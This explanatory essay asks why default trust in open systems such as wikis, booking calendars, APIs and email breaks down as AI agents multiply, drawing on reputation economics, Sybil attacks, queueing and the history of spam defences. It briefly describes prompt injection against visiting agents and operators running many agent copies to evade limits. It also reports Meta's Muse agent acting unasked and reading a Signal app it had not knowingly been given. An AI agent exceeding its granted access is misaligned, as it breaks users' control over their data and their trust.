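# When default trust toward AI agents stops working as they multiply

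## What does it mean for a shared system to trust newcomers by default?

An open-by-default system is a shared system that lets anyone read, write or book unless someone objects. On Wikipedia, for example, almost any visitor can change an article, and other editors deal with bad changes afterwards. Many calendar programs let a stranger who knows someone's email address add an invitation to that person's calendar, and many public data services answer every program that sends a properly formed request.

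All of these rely on default trust, which means treating an unknown participant as well-meaning until it shows otherwise. The people who run a system could check newcomers first instead. They might keep an allowlist, which is a list of known parties to let in, and refuse everyone else or hold them for checking. Checking newcomers takes staff time and turns away some people who would have been useful, while trusting everyone means that somebody later has to find and repair the damage. People who choose default trust expect that damage to be a smaller burden than checking everyone first.

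On MeatballWiki, a website where people who ran online communities shared their experiences, Jeff Gercken described trusting newcomers by default on the wireless network of a coffee shop in Louisville, Kentucky. The first version of the network required an account and a signed agreement, and it filtered what customers could see. Gercken had to reset passwords, configure strangers' laptops and deal with overfull log files. He replaced it with an open network that had a single page stating the rules, and apart from a few kids nobody seemed to misuse it. Another contributor, Sean Kleinjung, objected that those few might be enough to destroy whatever the network's owner wanted to protect, and that in many settings 99 per cent good behaviour is too little. Gercken had observed how rarely people misbehave, while Kleinjung was asking how much harm one of them can do. Default trust works in a coffee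 shop because misuse is rare and one person can do little harm.

### Reading, writing and claiming

A system can be open in one respect and closed in another, so it helps to separate what exactly a stranger may do.

Reading is the mildest permission. A weather service may offer a public API, an interface through which programs request data or actions. Any program can request tomorrow's forecast without using it up for others. Each request does use computing capacity, which the service's owner pays for. One reader costs so little that nobody bothers to count, so problems with reading nearly always come from volume. The usual defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or actions one identity may make in a given time.

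Writing to a shared system, such as editing a wiki page, changes what everyone else sees. A false sentence misleads readers until someone reads it and recognizes that it is false. The resource that runs short here is review capacity, the number of contributions that the people responsible can check in a given time. But a saved copy can restore the text perfectly.

Claiming means taking something scarce, such as Tuesday's ten o'clock slot in a dentist's online calendar. The claim immediately shuts out every other patient, even if the person who made it is honest. Cancelling only partly undoes this. Another patient may take the slot if it is cancelled on Monday, but not if it is cancelled at five past ten on Tuesday. Neither cancellation brings back a patient who saw a full calendar on Sunday and went elsewhere.

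In real systems, a single action can both add text and claim a limited resource. Squishy Computer's *wiki as a commons*, an essay on how wikis govern themselves, treats page titles as a wiki's scarce resource, so starting a page makes a small claim on that resource as well as adding text. Sending a calendar invitation puts text in front of the recipient and also requests an hour of their time.

### Why openness was cheap on the early wiki

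A wiki is a website whose readers can edit every page. According to MeatballWiki's *MeatballBackgrounder*, the programmer Ward Cunningham created the first one in 1995 to support an online collection of software design patterns. In a 2012 interview, extracted in *Ward Cunningham on identity* (MacFie, 2012), Cunningham recalled the attitude towards complete strangers: "Come on in and I'll trust you to contribute in good faith". Contributors to MeatballWiki later named this the principle of first trust. They argued that people are almost always trying to help, so good contributions will overwhelm the occasional bad one.

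That is a claim about human nature, and it would not have kept a wiki readable without some help from circumstances. Four conditions mattered.

**Taking part required human effort.** A visitor had to open a page, think of something to put there and type it. The FAQ of TWiki, an early imitator of Cunningham's software, concedes that letting anyone take part sounds like a recipe for rubbish, but replies that only people who can produce content make an impact on a wiki. Iwan Gabovitch, a MeatballWiki contributor, suggested that slow software helped too, because edit pages took so long to load that vandalism was no fun. Others recommended adding delay on purpose, such as a pointless "thank you" page after each edit. All this limited the gap between the effort of sending something and the effort the receiver needed to deal with it.

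Regulars came back to the same pages and recognised one another's names, so they had reputations to protect. MeatballWiki advised exposing wrongdoers in public rather than punishing them, on the theory that most people want to get along with others. This assumes that the embarrassed person stays around, and it works less well when people can escape a bad reputation by switching to a new pseudonym, which takes very little effort to create or abandon.

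**Others noticed odd behaviour.** Wikis ran largely on norms, which are unwritten or weakly enforced rules that members follow because others expect it and would notice a breach. Wiki software made breaches easy to notice by listing every recent change in one place. Unreal Wiki's *Wiki Protection*, the rules of a small wiki about the computer game Unreal, says, "The doors may be wide open, but everyone's watching you walk in." It adds that most regulars liked to see what others had been writing anyway. The watching was therefore a by-product of their interest in the subject, and it would last only as long as the list of changes was short enough to read for pleasure.

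**People could undo damage quickly.** To repair a page on Unreal Wiki, a reader opened the list of old versions, picked the latest undamaged one, clicked "Edit" and saved it. Restoring an afternoon's work took seconds, just as deleting it did. *DisRuption*, a page from Wikipedia's earliest period, concludes that vandals know this and therefore have little reason to try. For actions that nobody can reverse, MeatballWiki's contributors advised waiting until other members have had a chance to look.

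MeatballWiki's *Why does Wiki work, when there is no protection against vandalism?* argues that openness attracts a community of people who care about the site, so those who fix things far outnumber those who break them. The page is testimony from enthusiasts, and one of them, Evan Prodromou, warned there that advocates of wikis tend to treat a pet idea as a magic bullet. The early Wikipedia page is not much stronger evidence, since it reports only that disruption had not happened "too much" on a site that was still small. Still, both accounts show how people who ran wikis thought wikis worked, and the mechanism they describe is specific enough to predict how it could fail.

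MeatballWiki's *MotivationEnergyAndCommunity* comes close to predicting the failure. It says that wikis work as long as the community has vastly more energy than the people doing harm. Contributors had assumed that harmful motives fade, as when a teenage vandal gets bored or makes peace with the regulars. Advertising spam proved them wrong, because the profit motive does not fade, and the programs posting the spam kept going even where it earned nothing.

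If finding and repairing a bad edit takes one minute, sixty bad edits a day take up an hour of somebody's time, whether they come from sixty people or one program. The owner of a wiki for players of the game *Computer Harpoon* described a similar workload. The site had a few hundred registered users, of whom perhaps a dozen helped out, and it worked well for a long time. Then spam arrived, slowly at first, until the owner and the system's administrator were spending more than an hour a day clearing it away. They replaced default trust with an allowlist, closing the wiki to everyone except people they had authorised one by one. The owner wrote that "it is all about numbers", meaning that a wiki needs enough people to contribute and enough to enforce.

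Something similar happened to MeatballWiki itself. According to WikiIndex, a directory of wikis, spam halted editing there in July 2012, and the site had reopened by March 2021. Its software could already slow down a visitor who edited many pages and lock out an abusive one, but these features weren't enough to keep editing open.

### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as editing, booking or sending, over many steps with little human direction. According to Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes agents by their ability to plan and act without a person approving each step. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and whom others could hold responsible for it. For a personal assistant, that role may be shared between the subscriber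 who sets the task and the company that supplies the model and the computer it runs on.

Wikis had dealt with automated visitors for years, but those were simple bots following scripts that a person wrote in advance. Such a bot can post one advertisement to thousands of wikis because their edit forms look alike, but it usually breaks when a form changes. An agent chooses its own steps, so it has a good chance of getting through a form that nobody prepared it for. It also writes fluently. Fixers could often recognise a spam run at a glance from the repeated wording, but they have to read and check a well-written paragraph to find a wrong date in it. An operator can also run many copies of an agent at once, each doing what used to take a person's attention. An operator who passes off these copies as separate participants, to escape limits or outvote others, is carrying out a Sybil attack.

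Because AI agents can follow written instructions, they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it and the system mistakes it for an instruction. A wiki page or calendar invitation can contain such text, so an open system may harm the agents that visit it and, through them, their operators.

Agents of this kind are no longer rare. In October 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its personal agent, Muse, since 8 September, and that a quarter of adopters used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). An earlier count found that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to ChatGPT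 subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), but that figure is only an upper limit on the number of people using Dots.

Systems that receive agents may have to handle many more visits than the number of users suggests. In PYMNTS's *Muse and Instinct are coming. Is your business ready for personal assistants?*, a press release, the company nekuda points out that one request from a user can become repeated visits to the same service over hours or days, for example to check whether a reservation has opened up. The visits may arrive through the customer's own login, so the business cannot easily tell the agent from the person. Nekuda has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI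 gives a similar example in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, in which a Dot watches for suitable apartments across several websites.

Nobody in that example means any harm, which makes default trust awkward to apply. Default trust is a judgement about intentions, but the conditions that made it workable mostly concerned the burden on the system. A well-meaning agent can use up capacity just as a hostile one can.

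Some of the old friction survives, because users still have to approve some actions. According to Meta's launch material, as reported by Dynamic Business, Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. It can look things up without approval. Operators also don't always know what their agents are doing. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees complained in internal posts about actions they had never asked for. One said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly given it access to. An operator who is surprised by an agent's behaviour will find it hard to correct it before a stranger complains.

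Default trust is likely to fail at different points in different open systems. A public API never depended on its users recognising one another. A booking calendar could never undo changes as completely as a wiki, and a wiki with a dozen active members has far less capacity to review edits than Wikipedia. The evidence has to show which of the four conditions fail, in which kind of system, and at what number of agents.

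## Why does openness that works among a few people fail among many agents?

Openness fails among many agents through four separate mechanisms, and each starts at a different point. For example, a wiki may have far too few visitors to overwhelm its editors but still be unable to punish a visitor who cheats. Economists and computer scientists described most of these problems well before AI agents existed.

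### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models cooperation among people who can change their names very easily. In each round, strangers meet in pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what a player did under a given name in earlier rounds.

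Suppose each player returns for another round with probability d. An honest player among other honest players earns 1 + d + d² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). If everybody shuns a known cheat for good, a cheat earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore does at least as well as cheating when 1/(1 − d) is at least 2, or d is at least 1/2. At d = 0.9, a player stays for ten rounds on average, so an honest player can expect to earn 10, while a cheat earns 2.

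If anyone can take a new name for free and the group trusts newcomers, a cheat can collect 2, drop the name, and come back as a stranger to collect 2 again. Over ten rounds the cheat earns 20, twice what an honest player earns. No value of d makes honesty the better choice, because the cheat earns more in every round.

An entry fee f for each new name restores the threshold. Cheating gains 1 immediately (2 instead of 1) but costs f if there is a next round, so the expected cost is d × f. Honesty does at least as well as cheating when f is at least 1/d, or about 1.11 at d = 0.9. At that fee, the serial cheat still collects 20 over ten rounds but pays about 10 for nine new names, leaving it no better off than an honest player.

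The fee falls hardest on brief visitors. Someone who visits once to correct a date gains 1 by behaving well but would have to pay 1.11 to enter, so they stay away, while a one-time cheat gains 2 and still comes. Friedman and Resnick add the problem of unequal wealth. In their example, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. By the formula above, the fee has to be about 111 to deter rich players, which is far more than the 10 that a poor player's whole stay is worth.

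Groups that charge no fee can make newcomers "pay their dues" instead. Newcomers must cooperate, while established members are allowed to cheat them. Friedman and Resnick give a milder real-life example, an eBay seller who waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ships to a known buyer at once. Letting veterans cheat newcomers is wasteful, because it reduces their combined payoff from 2 to 1 and most newcomers have done nothing wrong. The arrangement is stable because a veteran who cheats another veteran has to start again as a newcomer under a new name. Veterans also have no reason to end it, because they benefit from it.

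The waste grows with turnover. The group loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring if one player in ten leaves each round, and about 14 per cent if one in four leaves. An operator who creates an agent for one task and then deletes it adds to that turnover.

A kinder group might trust newcomers by default and distrust them only in the round after somebody cheats. This works in a small group. If each member slips up 1 per cent of the time, a group of 20 gets through about 82 per cent of rounds without a slip. A group of 1,000 does so in only about one round in 23,000, so newcomers there almost always face suspicion. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large populations where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues. Of the results in this literature, this comes closest to explaining why trusting newcomers suited the early wiki but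 doesn't scale.

Their model keeps the stakes constant. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) lets them grow, since a better reputation brings an AI agent more business and therefore more to steal. Suppose an agent can either earn a 5 per cent fee on the money customers entrust to it or steal half. With $1,000 in hand, theft brings $450 more than honest work. With $100,000 it brings $45,000 more, and a fixed entry fee soon becomes trivial by comparison. The future income from a good reputation grows too, so the temptation to steal depends heavily on how quickly the agent can win business again under a new identity. A deposit that grows with the business, and that the agent forfeits if it cheats, would narrow the gap between theft and honest work, but it would also tie up honest operators' money.

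*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with the replacement of an agent's code. An operator can swap the model behind a trusted account overnight, and the account keeps its good record.

### Sybil attacks

When pseudonyms are easy to create, one party can pose as many people, either one after another or, in a Sybil attack, all at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a large system cannot in practice rule out such attacks without a trusted authority to issue identities.

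The argument starts from the premise that a system has little information about strangers. To tell whether two of them are separate parties, it can only set a task that one party could not do for both, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. If that member has a phone and someone else rents machines with a thousand times its power, the second party can pass as a thousand members. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the same machine can take the test repeatedly and pass as any number of members. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails, because an attacker who holds as many names as the rules require for vouching can use them to admit any number of others.

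The safeguards would work only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all members tested all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needed more members to vouch for it than there were bad actors. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

Any rule that counts participants is weak unless something limits how many identities one party can hold. A limit of 100 requests an hour per account lets a party with 50 accounts make 5,000. One operator with ten agents can outvote nine editors. Ratings are fragile too. *AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements of public registries on several blockchains, where AI agents collect feedback. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold.

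Sybil attacks are old, but anyone who wanted accomplices used to have to recruit people. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an attack by agents needs only computing power, and that an operator can run hundreds of copies under one credential. Agents already far outnumber their operators in some places. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. Some of those people may have had good reasons for running so many, but a poll of the agents would still be a poor measure of how many people held a view.

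The full remedy is an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, in practice this requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive and slow. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version that protects privacy, in which an intermediary issues each person one permanent pseudonym per community without learning which pseudonym it is. This would stop cheats from changing their names as well as from creating extra identities.

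### Queues

Even if every operator is honest and uses one name, the people in charge may receive more than they can review. Suppose a wiki's editors can review 50 contributions a week. In the simplest model of a queue, both the arrival times and the length of each review are random.

If the queue settles down, it must grow from any given length to the next as often as it shrinks back. It grows at the rate of arrivals and shrinks at 50 a week, so with 40 arrivals a week, each length is 40/50, or 0.8, times as common as the length just below it. The average number of contributions in the system is then 40/(50 − 40), or 4. That average also equals the arrivals per week multiplied by the average time each contribution spends in the system, so the average time is 4/40, or 0.1 week. In general, the average time in weeks is 1/(50 − arrivals per week).

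| Arrivals per week | Average time until a review is finished |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 week (about 4 hours) |
| 40 | 0.1 week (about 17 hours) |
| 45 | 0.2 week (a day and a half) |
| 48 | 0.5 week (three and a half days) |
| 49 | 1 week |
| 55 | no stable average; the backlog grows by 5 a week |

Delays appear even below 50 because editors cannot use Tuesday's idle hours for work that arrives on Friday. The closer they are to full capacity, the fewer idle hours they have to catch up after a busy spell.

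This is why the failure looks sudden. If arrivals start at 20 a week and rise by 10 per cent a month, they reach 39 after seven months. The formula then gives a delay of about 15 hours, which few contributors would complain about. Two months later arrivals are at 47 and the delay is about two and a half days. The month after that, with growth still at 10 per cent, arrivals pass 50 and the editors never catch up. In practice there would be even less warning, because actual waits lag behind the long-run averages while arrivals keep rising.

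Recovery is slow as well. At 55 arrivals a week, the backlog after a year is about 260 contributions, more than five weeks of work. Cutting arrivals to 50 a week would not clear it, and cutting them to 45 would take another year to do so.

The model holds review capacity fixed, which is optimistic because editors who face an endless backlog may quit. If two out of ten leave, capacity falls from 50 to 40, and a load of 45 is no longer manageable. On the early wiki, growth added some review capacity, because some of the people who came to write stayed to check other people's writing. An agent that arrives to complete its operator's task adds to the queue but usually adds no reviewers. Maintainers of open-source software have the same problem.

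### Correlated behaviour

The queue formula assumes that contributions arrive independently. Suppose 40 agents each submit one edit a week, but all on Monday morning, because they run on the same model and react to the same news. The weekly total is the same as before, but the editors need 0.8 of a week to reach the end of the pile, and the average time from submission to completed review rises from 0.1 week to about 0.4.

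Copies of one model behave more alike than people do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming any city in the world, and measured how often two respondents gave the same answer. Two people agreed 14 per cent of the time and two copies of a model 58 per cent. When the instructions promised a reward for matching, agreement rose to 31 per cent among people and 72 per cent among copies. When they promised a reward for giving different answers, agreement fell to 4 per cent among people and 27 per cent among copies. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but not to the human level. The results when differing was rewarded matter most for a booking system, because agents looking for a free slot do best when they choose different ones.

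*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that estimates of how alike models are depend on how much agreement one expects, and that the measured similarity can almost disappear under a different baseline. This is a serious problem for measuring similarity in general, but less of a problem for the owner of a server that receives 500 requests in the same second, who has to deal with them whatever the baseline.

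Agents don't necessarily learn to spread out after a few bad experiences. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, with 50 copies of a small GPT model that chose between two roads every day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and up to 100 when everyone used it, so an even split meant 60 minutes for all. Without a traffic report, almost every agent switched roads each morning. Nearly all of them sat in the same jam each day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Because each road carried about half the traffic over any two days, the two-day totals alone would not have shown the problem.

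When the researchers told the agents which road had been emptier the day before, the average travel time fell to 64 minutes. When they added a sentence warning that many drivers would see this and switch, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people with the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes, perhaps because some people habitually follow tips and others avoid them. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes compared with the agents' 80.

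How badly this goes depends on the model. The warning slowed copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 by only about 3 minutes and copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 5, and the small GPT model did much better when it reasoned before answering. But copies of a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing. Still, the experiment shows that agents can keep making the same bad choice even when they have evidence against it. The owner of an open system can hardly plan for this because, as Reid and colleagues note, nobody in an open environment can verify how many agents share a model.

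### Do Ostrom's principles survive?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had managed them for a long time without ruining them. In 1990 she published eight design principles that the lasting arrangements shared, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarizes. Some of the principles apply to agents better than others.

| Ostrom's principle | In a shared system with many agents |
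|---|---|
| Clear boundaries on who may use the resource | Still sound, but an open-by-default system starts without them |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Still sound; owners can set different rules for reading, writing and booking |
| Users can help change the rules | Unsafe while one party can cast many votes |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Works for counting actions; judging their quality uses up review capacity |
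| Penalties that start small and grow | Fails if names are cheap, since every offence looks like a first offence |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Needs an operator whom others can reach |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves | Still sound; it does not depend on who the users are |
| Small groups nested inside larger ones | Still sound; each operator could answer for its own agents |

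The first principle is that a commons needs a boundary around who can use it. The lasting commons Ostrom studied had members, and strangers could not simply turn up and fish. The early wiki had an informal boundary because taking part took effort. Agents remove that effort, so people who want a boundary now have to set one deliberately.

Mild first penalties work when people know one another. A farmer who takes too much water may have made a mistake, and will be back next season either way, so a gentle reminder keeps the peace at little risk. But an operator who can rename an agent after each offense gets only the gentle reminder every time. A harsh first penalty would deter that operator, but it would also punish honest newcomers for ordinary mistakes, which brings back the waste of treating newcomers badly until they prove themselves.

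Agents may also respond differently from people to talk. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that letting people talk in laboratory experiments reduced overuse of a shared resource, contrary to the predictions of game theory. *AgentCity* (2026) gives figures from the experiments Ostrom and others published in 1994. Groups reached 37 per cent of the possible benefit without communication, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose penalties on themselves. It also describes a 2025 repeat by Dante in which AI agents reached 100 per cent with agreements backed by penalties but failed when they could only talk. If that holds more widely, rules with penalties will transfer well to agents, but norms that rest on promises will not. The repeat used only five agents, all run by one party, so it doesn't show what would happen among thousands with different operators.

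### Could agents follow rules better than people?

A crowd of agents may be easier to live with than a crowd of people. People forget rules, get bored and make exceptions for themselves, while an agent can read a wiki's entire rulebook before every edit. Dante's agents also cooperated perfectly once breaking an agreement carried a penalty.

That is plausible for some rules. If a wiki requires a source for every date, and operators want their agents to comply, agents may well forget less often than human editors do. But a system can still fail when every agent obeys. Suppose the rule is one submission per agent per day. A hundred obedient agents send 700 submissions a week to editors who can review 50. A rule can even cause a surge of requests, for example by telling every agent that finds the service busy to try again on the hour.

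A lower error rate per agent would not necessarily preserve trust in newcomers either. In Friedman and Resnick's argument, that trust depends on the total number of mistakes the population makes in a round. If agents err a hundredth as often as people but are a hundred times as numerous, the total stays the same.

Agents that readily go along with their operators may also go along with others. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single persuasive adversary, placed among agents debating a question, cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

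The objection would hold in a system that caps the total load, divides it among operators rather than agents, spreads the agents' visits over time, and penalizes operators whose agents break rules. In that system, agents' reliable rule-following would be a real advantage over people. But the system would have to identify the operators before letting their agents in, so it would no longer rely on default trust.

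## What did email learn from spam?

Email began with default trust, most of which is now gone. Anyone who knows an address can still write to it, but the receiving mail server now checks the sender's identity and track record, and the message itself, before a person sees anything. The change took about thirty years, and spammers adapted at every step.

### From open relays to blocklists

In the early 1990s many mail servers were open relays, which forwarded messages from anyone to anyone. Administrators did this as a courtesy to one another, because connections were patchy and messages often had to pass through other servers to reach their destination. Forwarding strangers' mail put almost no load on a server as long as people typed their messages one at a time.

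The first famous abuse of this kind of openness happened on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement for help with the US green card lottery to more than 5,000 groups, most of which had nothing to do with immigration. Usenet had a strong norm against this, and readers noticed at once. Their complaints overwhelmed the lawyers' internet provider, which closed the account. But Canter and Siegel wanted customers and did not care what Usenet's regular users thought of them. They later wrote a book about how to advertise this way.

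Other advertisers turned to email. Clayton (2004), in the seminar *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, listed the spammers' methods in order, from throwaway dial-up accounts to open relays and later other people's home computers. A spammer could give an open relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay's owner paid to deliver it.

Administrators responded with blocklists, shared lists of the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam. The receiving server looks up the address of each machine that connects and refuses its mail if the address is listed. This gave owners of open relays a reason to close them, since a listed server could no longer deliver its own users' mail. To find new offenders, blocklist operators set up mailboxes that nobody uses, so any mail that arrives there must be unsolicited. One blocklist held 4 to 6 million addresses at any given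 time in 2008, according to *Spamalytics*, a study of how spammers make money (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008).

Spammers then needed machines that were not yet on a blocklist. They infected home computers and organised them into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that send mail on command. Kanich and colleagues followed 40,864 of these machines, and 81 per cent appeared on the blocklist at some point. Those that were unlisted at first typically went an hour and a half before they were caught. Spammers could use internet addresses as disposable pseudonyms, because each was soon useless but they had thousands more. The computers' owners were the ones who suffered from the listing.

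Content filters compare a message's wording and links with those of known spam, instead of judging the machine that sent it. Spammers responded with programs that varied every copy, but the filters still worked very well. In the test accounts that Kanich and colleagues set up, about 7 in 100,000 copies of a pharmacy advertisement reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A filtering device at the researchers' department let through 131 in 100,000. However, spammers can make up for losing nearly every message by sending more, and by one estimate they were sending over 120 billion messages a day.

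### Why one sale in 12 million was enough

Kanich and colleagues worked from inside a botnet called Storm to find out whether spam paid. Storm's controllers sent instructions to hijacked computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of those machines and changed the links in the instructions, so that anyone who clicked on an advertisement reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The experiment sent nobody extra spam. One of the copied sites was a pharmacy, where visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

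| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that receiving servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Postal advertising costs at least $250 per thousand letters, so at the same response rate one sale would cost about $3.1 million.

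The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. The pharmacy would probably have kept about half, leaving the sender around $4 per million. Hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million at the time, so anyone who hired them would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the advertisements themselves, partly because the pharmacy campaign used the same address lists as the messages that spread Storm. The owners already controlled the computers, so sending another million messages cost them almost nothing.

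The eight intermediates handled only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's traffic. Scaled up to all of it, sales would have averaged about $7,000 a day, or about $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a full year of sending would produce some $3.5 million in sales. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small sample. They also could not confirm that any of these customers would have paid. Still, the campaign could make money even if the true rate were several times lower, provided that sending stayed nearly free.

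Spam also helped replace the machines that blocklists had caught. In another campaign, about one in 265,000 recipients of a fake greeting card ran the attached program. The researchers estimated this was enough to add 3,500 to 8,500 computers to Storm every day.

### Charging senders in computation

If spam is profitable only because sending email is nearly free, a tiny charge per message should end it, but few people wanted to pay for email. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to use some computing time for each message instead. In 1997 Adam Back independently devised a version of this called Hashcash.

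Hashcash relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number, and computes the hash. It keeps changing the arbitrary number until the hash, written in binary, starts with an agreed number of zeros. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average (2 to the power of 20), and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer. Since the address is part of the text, the sender has to start again for every recipient. Sending ten million emails a day would therefore take a great many computers, though somebody who writes ten would hardly notice the extra work.

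In a 2004 paper also called *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be for two kinds of spammer.

A spammer who buys computers pays about $1 a day for each, including electricity and the connection, and wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers then charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, but had once charged 0.1 cents. Laurie and Clayton thought the higher price could return, because some advertisers made $50 or more on a sale. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 messages a day would cover the $1 cost and the $1 profit. The puzzle for each message has to take 43 seconds to limit a computer to that number.

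A spammer who hijacks computers doesn't pay for the computing, so the only limit is the number of machines. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million machines and aimed to cut spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail, which they put at 25 billion messages a day. That target allows 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per machine, so each puzzle has to take nearly six minutes to solve.

They estimated that an ordinary computer sent 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which they had to exempt.

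| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Daily work for a computer sending 60 messages | 43 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Customers who would sometimes exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last row comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Honest customers do worse when measured by the hour than by the day because many of them switch on their computers, send their mail and switch off, while a spammer's machines solve puzzles around the clock. Faster hardware would also help the spammer. Laurie and Clayton wanted honest and abusive use to differ by a factor of many thousands, but found a factor of 4 to 8.

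Adam Back replied that a sender could be required to solve a puzzle for the first contact only. Friends and colleagues would then write to each other without solving any, which would remove most of the burden on honest people. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that the paper was meant to test proof-of-work by itself, and that such exceptions brought many complications. Back was also using Hashcash more modestly than the paper assumed. Attaching a solved puzzle was optional, but a message with one was less likely to end up in the spam folder by mistake.

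Back's first suggestion, exempting known correspondents, is a good answer to the figures in the table. It also changes the scheme, because recipients must be able to tell that a message really comes from someone they know. Email also needs reliable identities before it can reduce the work required of senders as they build up good records.

### Proving who sent a message

The sender fills in the "From" line of an email, and for decades nothing stopped anyone from entering somebody else's address. Three checks now deal with this, and all of them concern the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

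**SPF** checks whether a machine is allowed to send mail for a domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers, and the receiving server looks for the connecting machine on that list. SPF takes the domain from the return address that the servers exchange during delivery. Readers rarely see this address, and it can differ from the "From" line.

With **DKIM**, the sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the domain's records. A valid signature confirms that the domain's owner approved the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.

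**DMARC** checks that these results belong to the sender the reader sees. Suppose a fraudster owns a domain, passes SPF and DKIM for it, and writes a bank's address in the "From" line. The message fails DMARC because the domains do not match. The bank can publish how it would like others to handle such failures and ask for reports of them (Herr, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains email's technical standards, put DMARC on its standards track only on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

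A spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars and legitimately pass all three checks. But authentication ties mail to a domain, so receivers can track the domain's reputation and no longer have to give a new one full trust. Google's *Email sender guidelines* tell senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, because a sudden jump from a domain without a history can lead Gmail to slow down or distrust its mail. This is a mild version of the dues that newcomers face in Friedman and Resnick's model.

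Since February 2024, Google has required everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google counts all the mail from a domain and its subdomains together, so splitting a mailing between two subdomains does not keep a sender below the threshold. A sender who reaches it once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

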